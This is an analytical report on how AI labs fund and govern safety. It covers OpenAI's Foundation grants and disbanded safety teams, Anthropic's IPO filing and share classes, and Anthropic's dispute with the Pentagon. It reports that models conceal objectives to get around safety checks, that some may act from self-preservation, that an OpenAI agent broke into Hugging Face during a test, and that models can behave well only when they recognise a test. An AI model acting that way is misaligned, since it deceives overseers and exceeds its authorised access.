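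The Foundation can afford the $25 billion on paper. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The $167 billion total made it the largest charity in the United States, and $25 billion is about 15% of that. But it started 2025 with about $14 million on hand, and nearly all of its new wealth is stock in OpenAI, which is unlisted. To pay out billions, it will probably have to sell shares or borrow against them, which should become easier if OpenAI goes public.

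The Foundation has a conflict of interest because it can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and doing so could lower the price of the shares that pay for its grants. The mission-only rule formally addresses this conflict by barring directors from considering stockholders' finances, including the Foundation's, on safety questions. But the directors will still know that halting a release could cost the Foundation money.

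In March 2026 the Foundation gave its first yearly target. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, wrote that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The $1 billion is not in addition to the $25 billion, since Taylor said it included early investments toward the larger sum. The announcements since then overlap in the same way:

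| Date | Sum | Purpose | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Health research and AI resilience | Commitment, no end date |
| December 2025 and June 2026 | $50 million | Community nonprofits | Awarded in two rounds |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion | All programmes | Target for the next year |
| April 2026 | $100 million | Life sciences, mainly Alzheimer's disease | First grants |
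| May 2026 | $250 million | AI's effects on jobs and the economy | New programme |
| June 2026 | More than $130 million | AI resilience | Grants being finalised |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 community nonprofits | Grantees selected |

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that by early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It therefore appears to have reached its target early, at least in approvals. Its giving has also grown very fast. The nonprofit reported grants of $2.6 million for 2023 and $7.6 million for 2024 in OpenAI's tax filings, and about $41 million for 2025.

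The pace is still slow for the size of the promise. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would need more than 25 years to spend $25 billion on the two programmes, because some of the yearly money goes to community groups outside them. US law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. The Foundation is exempt because it still qualifies as a public charity, a status that the legal scholar Ellen Aprill examines in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* The Foundation also has a practical reason to start slowly. In a recruitment notice, it described its team as "still small" and listed more than 20 open jobs.

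### How a grant differs from compute

Safety research inside a lab takes chips from other teams. A grant from the Foundation takes nothing from those teams, because it is funded from the Foundation's shareholding. We can therefore learn little from such a grant about how OpenAI chooses between safety and new products when both need the same chips.

The subjects differ too. A grant to study Alzheimer's disease is not AI safety funding, though it may do a great deal of good. AI resilience is closer, and Zaremba lists four areas within it: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, studying AI's effects on young people, and AI model safety. Only model safety, which Zaremba says is meant "to solidify humanity's control of the models we create", resembles the Superalignment team's work. When the Foundation announced $130 million for all four areas, it had not published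 a figure for model safety. The full $130 million is about what OpenAI was due to spend on compute per day in 2026, based on the $50 billion budget that Epoch AI reported.

Zaremba defends the broader focus. He writes that the early OpenAI team believed a good outcome depended primarily on solving the technical alignment problem, which he now considers only part of what is needed. In *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, an interview with Alex Heath (2026), he said that even the safest models would not solve the problem of lost jobs. He added that "there is no way to align fire", so society has to be resilient to the outcomes.

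Zaremba has a point about misuse and jobs. A perfectly obedient model could still help a criminal or put people out of work, and no amount of alignment research at OpenAI would fix that. The analogy with fire is weaker for the problem that Sutskever and Leike described in 2023. Unlike fire, a system much smarter than people might pursue goals and hide its intentions, and the equivalent of better building codes would not help much against it. Zaremba seems to accept this, since he calls alignment critical and warns that models could deceive us or pursue goals beyond their design.

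Outside grants also offer more independence than internal spending. Zaremba notes that AI companies already invest substantially in model safety, and he wants independent institutions to evaluate their models as well. An outside researcher can publish a finding that embarrasses OpenAI, and has no manager there who can reassign the project's computing chips to a product launch.

But outsiders need chips and access to the best models, and cash doesn't always buy these when the labs themselves are short. The Foundation appears to know this, as it has created an AI Resources team. In a job advert for the team, *Program Officer, AI Resources*, the Foundation asks recruits to secure model access from OpenAI, explore deals to buy or rent compute, and study whether giving such resources directly "creates more value than cash".

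The California memorandum gives the Foundation some leverage, because it requires the company to provide, free of charge, the models, tools, research and staff the Foundation reasonably needs for the mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The memorandum does not list raw compute among its examples, but its wording is broad enough that the Foundation could ask for it. A large transfer of compute would be much closer to the 2023 pledge than any of the grants so far, because the company would have to give up something it wanted for itself.

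### The teams that OpenAI closed

While these public commitments grew, OpenAI broke up more of its dedicated safety groups. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned after more than six years, and OpenAI moved the AGI Readiness team's work into other departments. Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and he cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

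The Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, lost two leaders in under a year. OpenAI moved the first, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 to work on healthcare uses of AI. A spokesperson said OpenAI had spread preparedness work across teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety measures, and had put the decisions under a single internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The group's leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would combine continuity with fresh perspectives.

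In February 2026 OpenAI also ended its Mission Alignment team, again on the grounds that the work would continue elsewhere in the company.

This arrangement is defensible. Engineers who build a model are well placed to fix its faults, and others can end up ignoring a separate safety team, as happened when the Superalignment team asked for chips.

Spread-out safety work is very hard to count or defend. The Superalignment team's shortage became public because the team had a name, a leader and a promised amount, so its members could tell when they weren't getting it. An engineer who spends a third of the week on safety has nothing comparable to point to, and that third can shrink without anyone announcing a change. One former employee said that even inside OpenAI it was hard to tell what the company had promised, whether it had done it and who was working on it. The closures removed several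 of the places where a cut in safety spending would have shown, though they don't prove that OpenAI made one, and spending may have risen.

### "Safely" in the tax filings

OpenAI's nonprofit changed its mission statement over the same period. In its tax filing for 2023, it said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". It dropped the word "safely" in its filing for 2024, and Charity Navigator, which rates charities, now lists the mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

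The shorter wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had used it elsewhere for years, including in its statement on Altman's firing. The legally important version of the mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the California memorandum kept in force. Delaware describes that mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology. The part of the filing about grants, by contrast, added a mention of safety. For 2023 the nonprofit wrote that it had supported charities focused on "technology, economic impact and justice", and for 2024 it listed AI research and safety.

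### Announcements under pressure

In April 2026, OpenAI announced a Safety Fellowship to fund research by people outside the company, hours after the *New Yorker* published its investigation of Altman. The article had raised the 20% pledge again. Four people who had worked on or closely with the Superalignment team told the reporters that the team had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, and one researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. OpenAI disputed that it had kept better hardware for work that made money.

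OpenAI is very unlikely to have designed the fellowship in the hours after the article appeared, though it may have chosen the announcement date in response. Such programmes are common. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes similar support that Google, Microsoft and Meta offer to outside or visiting researchers. The fellowship did not address the article's complaint, which concerned chips for researchers inside OpenAI.

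In September, OpenAI made a much larger pledge of $1 billion to help the operators of essential US services defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Two months earlier, one of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The pledge covers AI tools, training and technical help. To the extent that OpenAI provides its own products and values them at the usual price, the programme will cost it less than $1 billion and may win it customers. The programme could still protect many hospitals and power companies, but it would not make OpenAI's agents less likely to break out of a test, the failure that prompted the scrutiny.

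## What do labs tell investors about the cost and value of safety?

Anthropic has told investors that AI could endanger humanity, that its directors must consider more than profit, and that ordinary shareholders will have almost no say in how they do so. It does not appear to have told investors how much it spends on safety. Most of these statements come from the S-1 Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, just over three weeks before its shares began trading.

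OpenAI made most of its safety pledges in blog posts, letters and posts on X. An S-1 is better evidence because people who buy the shares can sue over a false or misleading statement in it. But the threat of lawsuits also encourages a company's lawyers to list every risk they can think of, since shareholders will struggle to sue over a risk the company warned them about, and to leave out promises the company might break. A specific commitment in an S-1, such as a minimum budget for safety, would therefore be much better evidence of a company's priorities than a general warning.

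### Mission, profit and extinction

On the cover of the filing, Anthropic says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. It doesn't rank the three there, so directors could probably defend either delaying a release for more testing or keeping to the schedule because the revenue would pay for research.

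The warnings to investors are much more vivid. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business. Like other companies, Anthropic lists competition and regulation, but it also warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. The filing describes increasingly autonomous systems that might cause large-scale harm without human involvement because they are misaligned or trying to preserve themselves.

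Some of these warnings concern what safety spending can achieve. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. The company adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". So an investor can't assume that doubling the safety budget would halve the danger, or even that Anthropic could tell whether it had fallen.

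A week later Anthropic amended the filing and added another warning. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company now expected it might "imminently" reach a safety framework threshold it calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This means its AI might soon speed up its own research enough to trigger extra safety rules.

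Nolan thinks these may be the wildest risk disclosures any company has made before going public. Mowshowitz thinks they are too tame. He complains that they mention existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic mostly treats alignment as an ordinary technical problem. The two are judging the disclosures by different standards. Any mention of extinction is startling compared with a normal prospectus. But Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and "could pose" is very mild wording for a risk that large, because a company could use the same words about a one-in-a-million chance. If Amodei's estimate is anywhere near right, the risk matters more than anything else in the filing, so Mowshowitz's complaint seems fair.

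### What the accounts leave out

Anthropic gives investors precise figures for many other items. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in almost $17.0 billion and made an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term deals and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. It had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

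There seems to be no comparable figure for safety. US accounting rules don't require one, and the cost would be spread across salaries, chips, testing and security. Anthropic would have to decide what counts as safety spending and choose to publish the total.

Anthropic's presentation to investors also grouped safety research with frontier research. On its website for the share sale, the company divided its roadshow video (the pitch a company makes to investors before a listing) into eleven chapters. One was titled "Frontier and safety research", while three customers, Bristol Myers Squibb, Accenture and AIG, each had their own chapter. The two kinds of research do overlap, but investors can't tell the balance between them from the title.

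A shortage of cash can't be limiting Anthropic's safety work. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the listing, out of $141 billion the company had raised. On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of about 956 million new shares at $83 each, which comes to about $79 billion before fees. Chips, qualified people and how highly the company's leaders rank the work are more likely limits. A dollar figure for safety would be useful to investors, but they would probably learn more from the share of research compute that goes to safety.

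The donation programme was Anthropic's largest non-business cost in the quarter. Without that $2.0 billion charge, the company would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion instead of a loss. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into what it calls its Public Benefit Fund (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Those shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Like the OpenAI Foundation's billions, they can do a lot of good without giving the company's safety researchers any more chips.

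### Does safety win customers?

Anthropic's case to investors combines several claims about safety, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. The most commercial claim is that safe models sell better, which gives investors a reason to value safety even if they don't care about extinction. Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to large businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability".

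According to the filing, by the end of September 2026 more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. These figures show that businesses buy Claude, but they could be buying it because it writes good code. To support the claim about safety, Anthropic would need evidence that customers chose Claude over an equally capable but less safe model.

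However, Anthropic's revenue grew by only 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling between the first and the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with those of its rivals. If he is right, customers reacted to capability, and a reputation for safety didn't keep them. This is evidence from only one quarter, and he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal.

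Another worry is that talking about safety means talking about danger. A commentary in Fortune (2026) agreed that Anthropic's safety-first positioning reassures corporate buyers, but suggested that Amodei's habit of telling everyone how risky AI is "might be part of the problem".

### Does it keep the company out of trouble?

Safety spending could also be worth the money if it prevents an accident that would ruin the company. In the filing, Anthropic warns that criminals already use AI to find software vulnerabilities and write malware, and that misuse in biology could do even more harm. It also warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

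That warning matters even more to the public than to shareholders. Shareholders can lose no more than the price of their shares, but the damage to everyone else has no such limit. If an accident did ten times as much damage as the company was worth, Anthropic's owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost, and the victims and their governments would have to pay whatever insurers couldn't. A lab that spent on safety only to protect its shareholders would therefore spend far too little. The directors' duty to consider people outside the company is supposed to make up the difference, but the filing does not appear to give a figure for that either.

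Safety might also lead governments to treat a lab more gently. Anthropic's record complicates this claim, because it refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, and the resulting dispute with the Pentagon is now among the business risks it lists. More generally, the claim would be weaker if, after a run of serious incidents, careless labs paid no more in damages and fines and lost no more sales than careful ones.

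### Does safety work need a frontier lab?

Anthropic was founded on the argument that labs which care about safety must stay at the frontier, which also lets it offer investors growth and safety in a single investment.

This argument has some merit. If models are learning to conceal their objectives, as Anthropic says its own are, then researchers need access to those models to study the problem, because older or smaller ones may not behave the same way. But having access to a model is different from building it first or selling it. If outside researchers with good access to finished models produced equally useful results, the safety argument for running a frontier company would be much weaker.

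The filing's stronger argument for staying at the frontier is commercial. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve the next generation of AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A lab with no interest in safety could make the same argument. The argument also conflicts somewhat with the warning that faster AI-driven progress may soon trigger extra safety rules, because that progress is what investors are paying for.

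The compute contracts make it harder to change course. The $895.4 billion in payments equals about thirteen years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate, though the payments are spread over two decades and the company expects to grow. Still, a lab that has signed for that many chips needs a steady supply of better models to pay for them, and a long pause would be very expensive.

Early investors may have heard a different pitch. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the accusation that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Investors who bought shares in 2026 could not have had that impression.

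### Will shareholders accept lower profits?

Anthropic also needs investors to tolerate decisions that cost them money. The filing warns them about this, and Mowshowitz titles one section of his commentary on it "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that the public benefit duty could lead some investors to discount the stock. It called the duty more significant than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

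Any discount was hard to see from outside. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and a few existing shareholders raised a record $81.3 billion in the IPO, and that Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately. Amodei celebrated the first day of trading by saying that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start.

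The demand for shares doesn't prove that the buyers would accept a sacrifice, because they may have expected it to be small. The filing encouraged that expectation if Mowshowitz is right that it plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear costs for safety. Labs are usually accused of exaggerating that willingness. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow the development of frontier models only if the whole industry did. Yet on 30 November, less than two weeks after the listing, Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run without waiting for anyone else. The delay seems to confirm his suspicion that the company was more willing to bear costs than the filing suggested, and to contradict his reading of what it told investors about pacing.

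A company that reassures investors in this way can disappoint its early supporters. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now losing allies who helped to make it, and describes its split with the safety movement as acrimonious. The harder test with shareholders will come when a safety decision visibly costs the company a quarter's growth. If the share price fell and Anthropic then reversed the decision, one could fairly conclude that shareholders had not accepted the bargain, whatever they had read in the prospectus.

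### Who could hold Anthropic to it?

Shareholders who disliked such a decision could sell their shares, but they couldn't vote it down. Anthropic has five classes of stock and separates voting power from financial ownership to an unusual degree.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
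| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", however they vote. Futurism's Victor Tangermann nevertheless argued on the day of the listing that Anthropic would now be beholden "first and foremost" to its shareholders (Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*). He is wrong about shareholders' voting power, but his claim may prove more accurate about the pressure on Anthropic, because a company that pays staff partly in shares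 and has enormous compute bills will care about its share price even if nobody can fire its directors over it.

The founders have long-lasting but not permanent control through a single Class F share, which expires if fewer than three of the seven remain in the holding company for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the share, its votes are split in the same proportion as the public's, so a serious falling-out between the founders would give ordinary shareholders a real say. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that. The pledge weakens the personal motive to chase profit but doesn't remove it, because each founder would still keep about $4 billion, and any cause they support would also get more if the shares went up.

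The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the other important power, which is to choose most of the directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October 2026, four of the five seats were filled. The trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. All four are distinguished, but none became known for work in AI safety.

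The Trust's power is also quite indirect. Tangermann writes that it can delay or stop the release of a model, but the power described on the filing's cover is to choose directors, who would have to make that decision themselves. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told *The Verge* that the trustees have no "decision-making authority over day to day decisions". One former employee doubted that the Trust had any meaningful power, which goes too far, because the ability to replace most of a board is about as much power as outsiders ever get over a company. But that ability is poorly suited to adjusting a research budget, because the trustees would need to know that safety teams were short of chips, care enough to act, and be willing to threaten directors over it.

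The Trust has not always held its board majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong written shortly before the filing, reported that the Trust was entitled to four of the seven board seats but had left one empty. Its three directors therefore faced three others, and Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie until the Trust filled the seat. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs the Trust is not public.

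It is therefore hard to know how anyone could get rid of the Trust. In the company's pre-listing certificate, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override it, and presumed that the private agreement allowed some large majority to dissolve it. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, which may be one of the limited matters on which Class E shares vote. If that reading is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff improvised in November 2023, when they threatened to leave unless the board took Sam Altman back. It is unclear how Anthropic's staff would use that power in a dispute over safety, since many of them joined for the mission and many own a great deal of stock.

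The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* After the founders' share expires, according to the same report, the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which slows down anyone trying to take over a company by electing new directors. The Trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so Anthropic can skip the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee, and it has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

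Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to balance its interests if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, about 24,100 shares would be enough, so many investors could sue. Winning would be difficult, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Members of the public can't sue under this rule, although the mission is meant to benefit them. Directors must also send shareholders a statement at least every two years on how the company has promoted its public benefit. Anthropic could include its safety spending in that statement, and shareholders could reasonably ask it to.

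Tangermann also cites Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, who told *The Verge* that the Trust and the founders together hold the real power, and that everyone else can only decide whether to trust them to weigh society's interests fairly. That's about right, since the structure protects Anthropic's leaders well from investors who want less spending on safety, but does much less to protect the public if those leaders decide to spend less themselves.

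### What other labs have told investors

OpenAI used to give investors an even blunter warning than Anthropic's. Under its old capped-profit structure, it told them that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", that its mission took precedence over profit, and that it might never make a profit. The restructuring of October 2025 replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing, which lets a company show regulators a draft before the public sees it. When it publishes an S-1, an obvious point to check is how it explains the mission-only rule to people buying shares, since that rule requires directors to ignore shareholders on safety questions.

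Google made a similar promise when it went public in 2004. Under the heading "Don't be evil", its founders wrote to prospective shareholders that the company would do good things for the world "even if we forgo some short term gains". They too kept special shares, and they still control about half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Since early 2019, Alphabet has warned in its annual reports that AI products can raise ethical, legal and technical problems that may hurt its brands and the demand for its services. This much more conventional language treats safety as one business risk among dozens, roughly as one would expect from a company that makes most of its money from advertising. Google is a useful precedent for Anthropic because its promise faded from view even though its founders kept control.

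Elon Musk's xAI shows that a lab's status as a benefit corporation may not last. Musk set up the company in Nevada in 2023 with that status, which is much like Anthropic's. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up the status by May 2024 without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026 and went public that June, so investors now get the lab as one part of a much larger business. Giving up the status would be harder at Anthropic, because the board would have to propose it and the Trust chooses most of the board.

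Unlike all of these labs, Safe Superintelligence promised to sell nothing until it had built its only planned product, a safe superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever founded the company in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. They wrote that this business model would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". That sounded like a direct response to the experience of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which Sutskever had co-led, because a company with no customers can't take chips away from safety researchers to serve them.

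Investors put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence within three months of its launch and reportedly another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, though the company had no revenue. So at least some investors will fund a lab that promises to ignore the market for a while. This is better evidence of patience than anything in Anthropic's listing, where buyers were also getting a fast-growing business.

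But the insulation depends on the investors staying patient and the money lasting. The founding announcement described no trust, special shares or other legal barrier to preserve it if either condition failed, and it set aside no share of money or compute for safety. The founders planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, and treated the two as one engineering problem, so an investor would have found the safety budget as hard to separate out as at Anthropic. Competition can also affect a company that has no customers. Gross left for Meta in the summer of 2025, and that November Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something earlier than planned, partly because he saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI before superintelligence arrives.

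## What do labs tell customers, and do customers pay for safety?

Labs tell customers that safe AI is dependable, keeps their data private and rarely embarrasses them. Businesses pay for those qualities, but there is little evidence that they pay for research on severe risks, such as a model that acts outside its developers' control. The biggest test so far came in early 2026, when the US military cut ties with Anthropic because the company refused to allow two uses of Claude. Claude then topped the app charts and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled by June, but the refusal is probably not the main reason for that growth.

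### What a business buys

A business may want legal protection as well as privacy and accurate, inoffensive answers. Since November 2023, for example, OpenAI has offered to defend business customers against copyright claims over its models' output.

Labs also advertise their safety work by publishing it. In August 2025 Anthropic released a report on how people had misused Claude, and the consulting firm Forrester called it essential reading for heads of information security, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Heads of information security often help choose which AI their company buys.

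The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the military. These are alignment training, safeguards that can sometimes intervene during misuse, and a usage policy that prohibits certain applications.

The training overlaps most with research on severe risks, since it can make a model both safer and more useful. The overlap is smaller for safeguards. If Claude refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, the public is safer, but a law firm that uses Claude to draft contracts doesn't get better contracts. The firm would be just as safe if it bought a rival's model and left others to pay for the safeguard.

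There is even less overlap for hidden faults. The US military and its cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare the answers with those of people and other models. These tests should reveal a model that is bad at the job, but might well miss one that behaves well only because it recognises the test. Research on severe risks tries to detect that sort of failure, but customers are unlikely to pay extra for a difference they can't see.

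Two kinds of safety, customer confidentiality and misuse monitoring, can also conflict. In Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, the monitoring safeguard gives prompts a risk score but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores. This protects the customer's confidentiality but removes most of Anthropic's ability to notice misuse.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

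US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a person making the decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

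That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first argument is close to an ordinary supplier's warning about what its product can't do, but the second is about law and politics and would still apply to a better model.

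On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or the department might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

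Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The department formalised the designation on 3 March. The following morning its negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing contract terms.

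### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department on 27 February. The Intercept (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the agreement included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. It also claims that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier deal for classified use, including Anthropic's, and says OpenAI had asked the department to offer every lab the same terms.

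The two labs' red lines looked similar, but the department rewarded OpenAI and blacklisted Anthropic, probably because OpenAI's limits relied more on existing law. Altman said the department already reflected these principles "in law and policy", which doesn't answer Amodei's concern that the law is out of date. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that the supposed protections might not prevent mass surveillance, and The Intercept complained that OpenAI had offered no proof. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. OpenAI announced changes to the agreement the following week. Customers who wanted to choose the more careful lab mostly had to compare what the two companies said about their contracts.

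### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. By then the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

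A month later Anthropic lost a case over a parallel designation, which the department had made under a different statute. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. The majority found that the department had enough reason to doubt whether the military could depend on Claude, given the limits built into the model and the contract dispute. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk.

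On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect after the September decision, so Anthropic has won against one designation and, for now, lost against the other.

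The majority's reasoning is awkward for labs that market safety as reliability. Anthropic said it was refusing partly because Claude wasn't reliable enough for the job, but the department saw a supplier that might refuse as unreliable.

### What happened to the two businesses

The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February, which Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* puts at roughly $14 billion.

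The ban on dealing with contractors was much more dangerous to Anthropic. The company told the court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic was seeking a court order, so it had a reason to overestimate the losses, but the government submitted nothing to rebut its forecast. Lin's March injunction then limited the damage, so nobody can know how much Anthropic would have lost without it.

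The department itself did leave, saying by mid-June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic on a deal worth up to $200 million. On 1 May, however, the department announced agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies, including Google and Microsoft, for AI on its classified networks.

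Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's best model. In April the company announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it, according to news reports cited in Lin's order. For some buyers, the quality of the model seems to have outweighed the blacklisting.

Consumers reacted faster than businesses. Claude climbed more than 20 places in under a week to become the most downloaded app in the United States on 28 February, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026) estimates that US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher that day than the day before.

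That figure means that about four times as many people deleted the app as on the previous day, not that a large share of users left. If one user in a thousand normally deletes ChatGPT on a given day, about four in a thousand did so that Saturday. Sensor Tower also found that uninstalls averaged three times their usual level from 28 February to 3 March. Those four days therefore added roughly eight days' worth of ordinary deletions to the usual number, a noticeable increase but not a mass departure.

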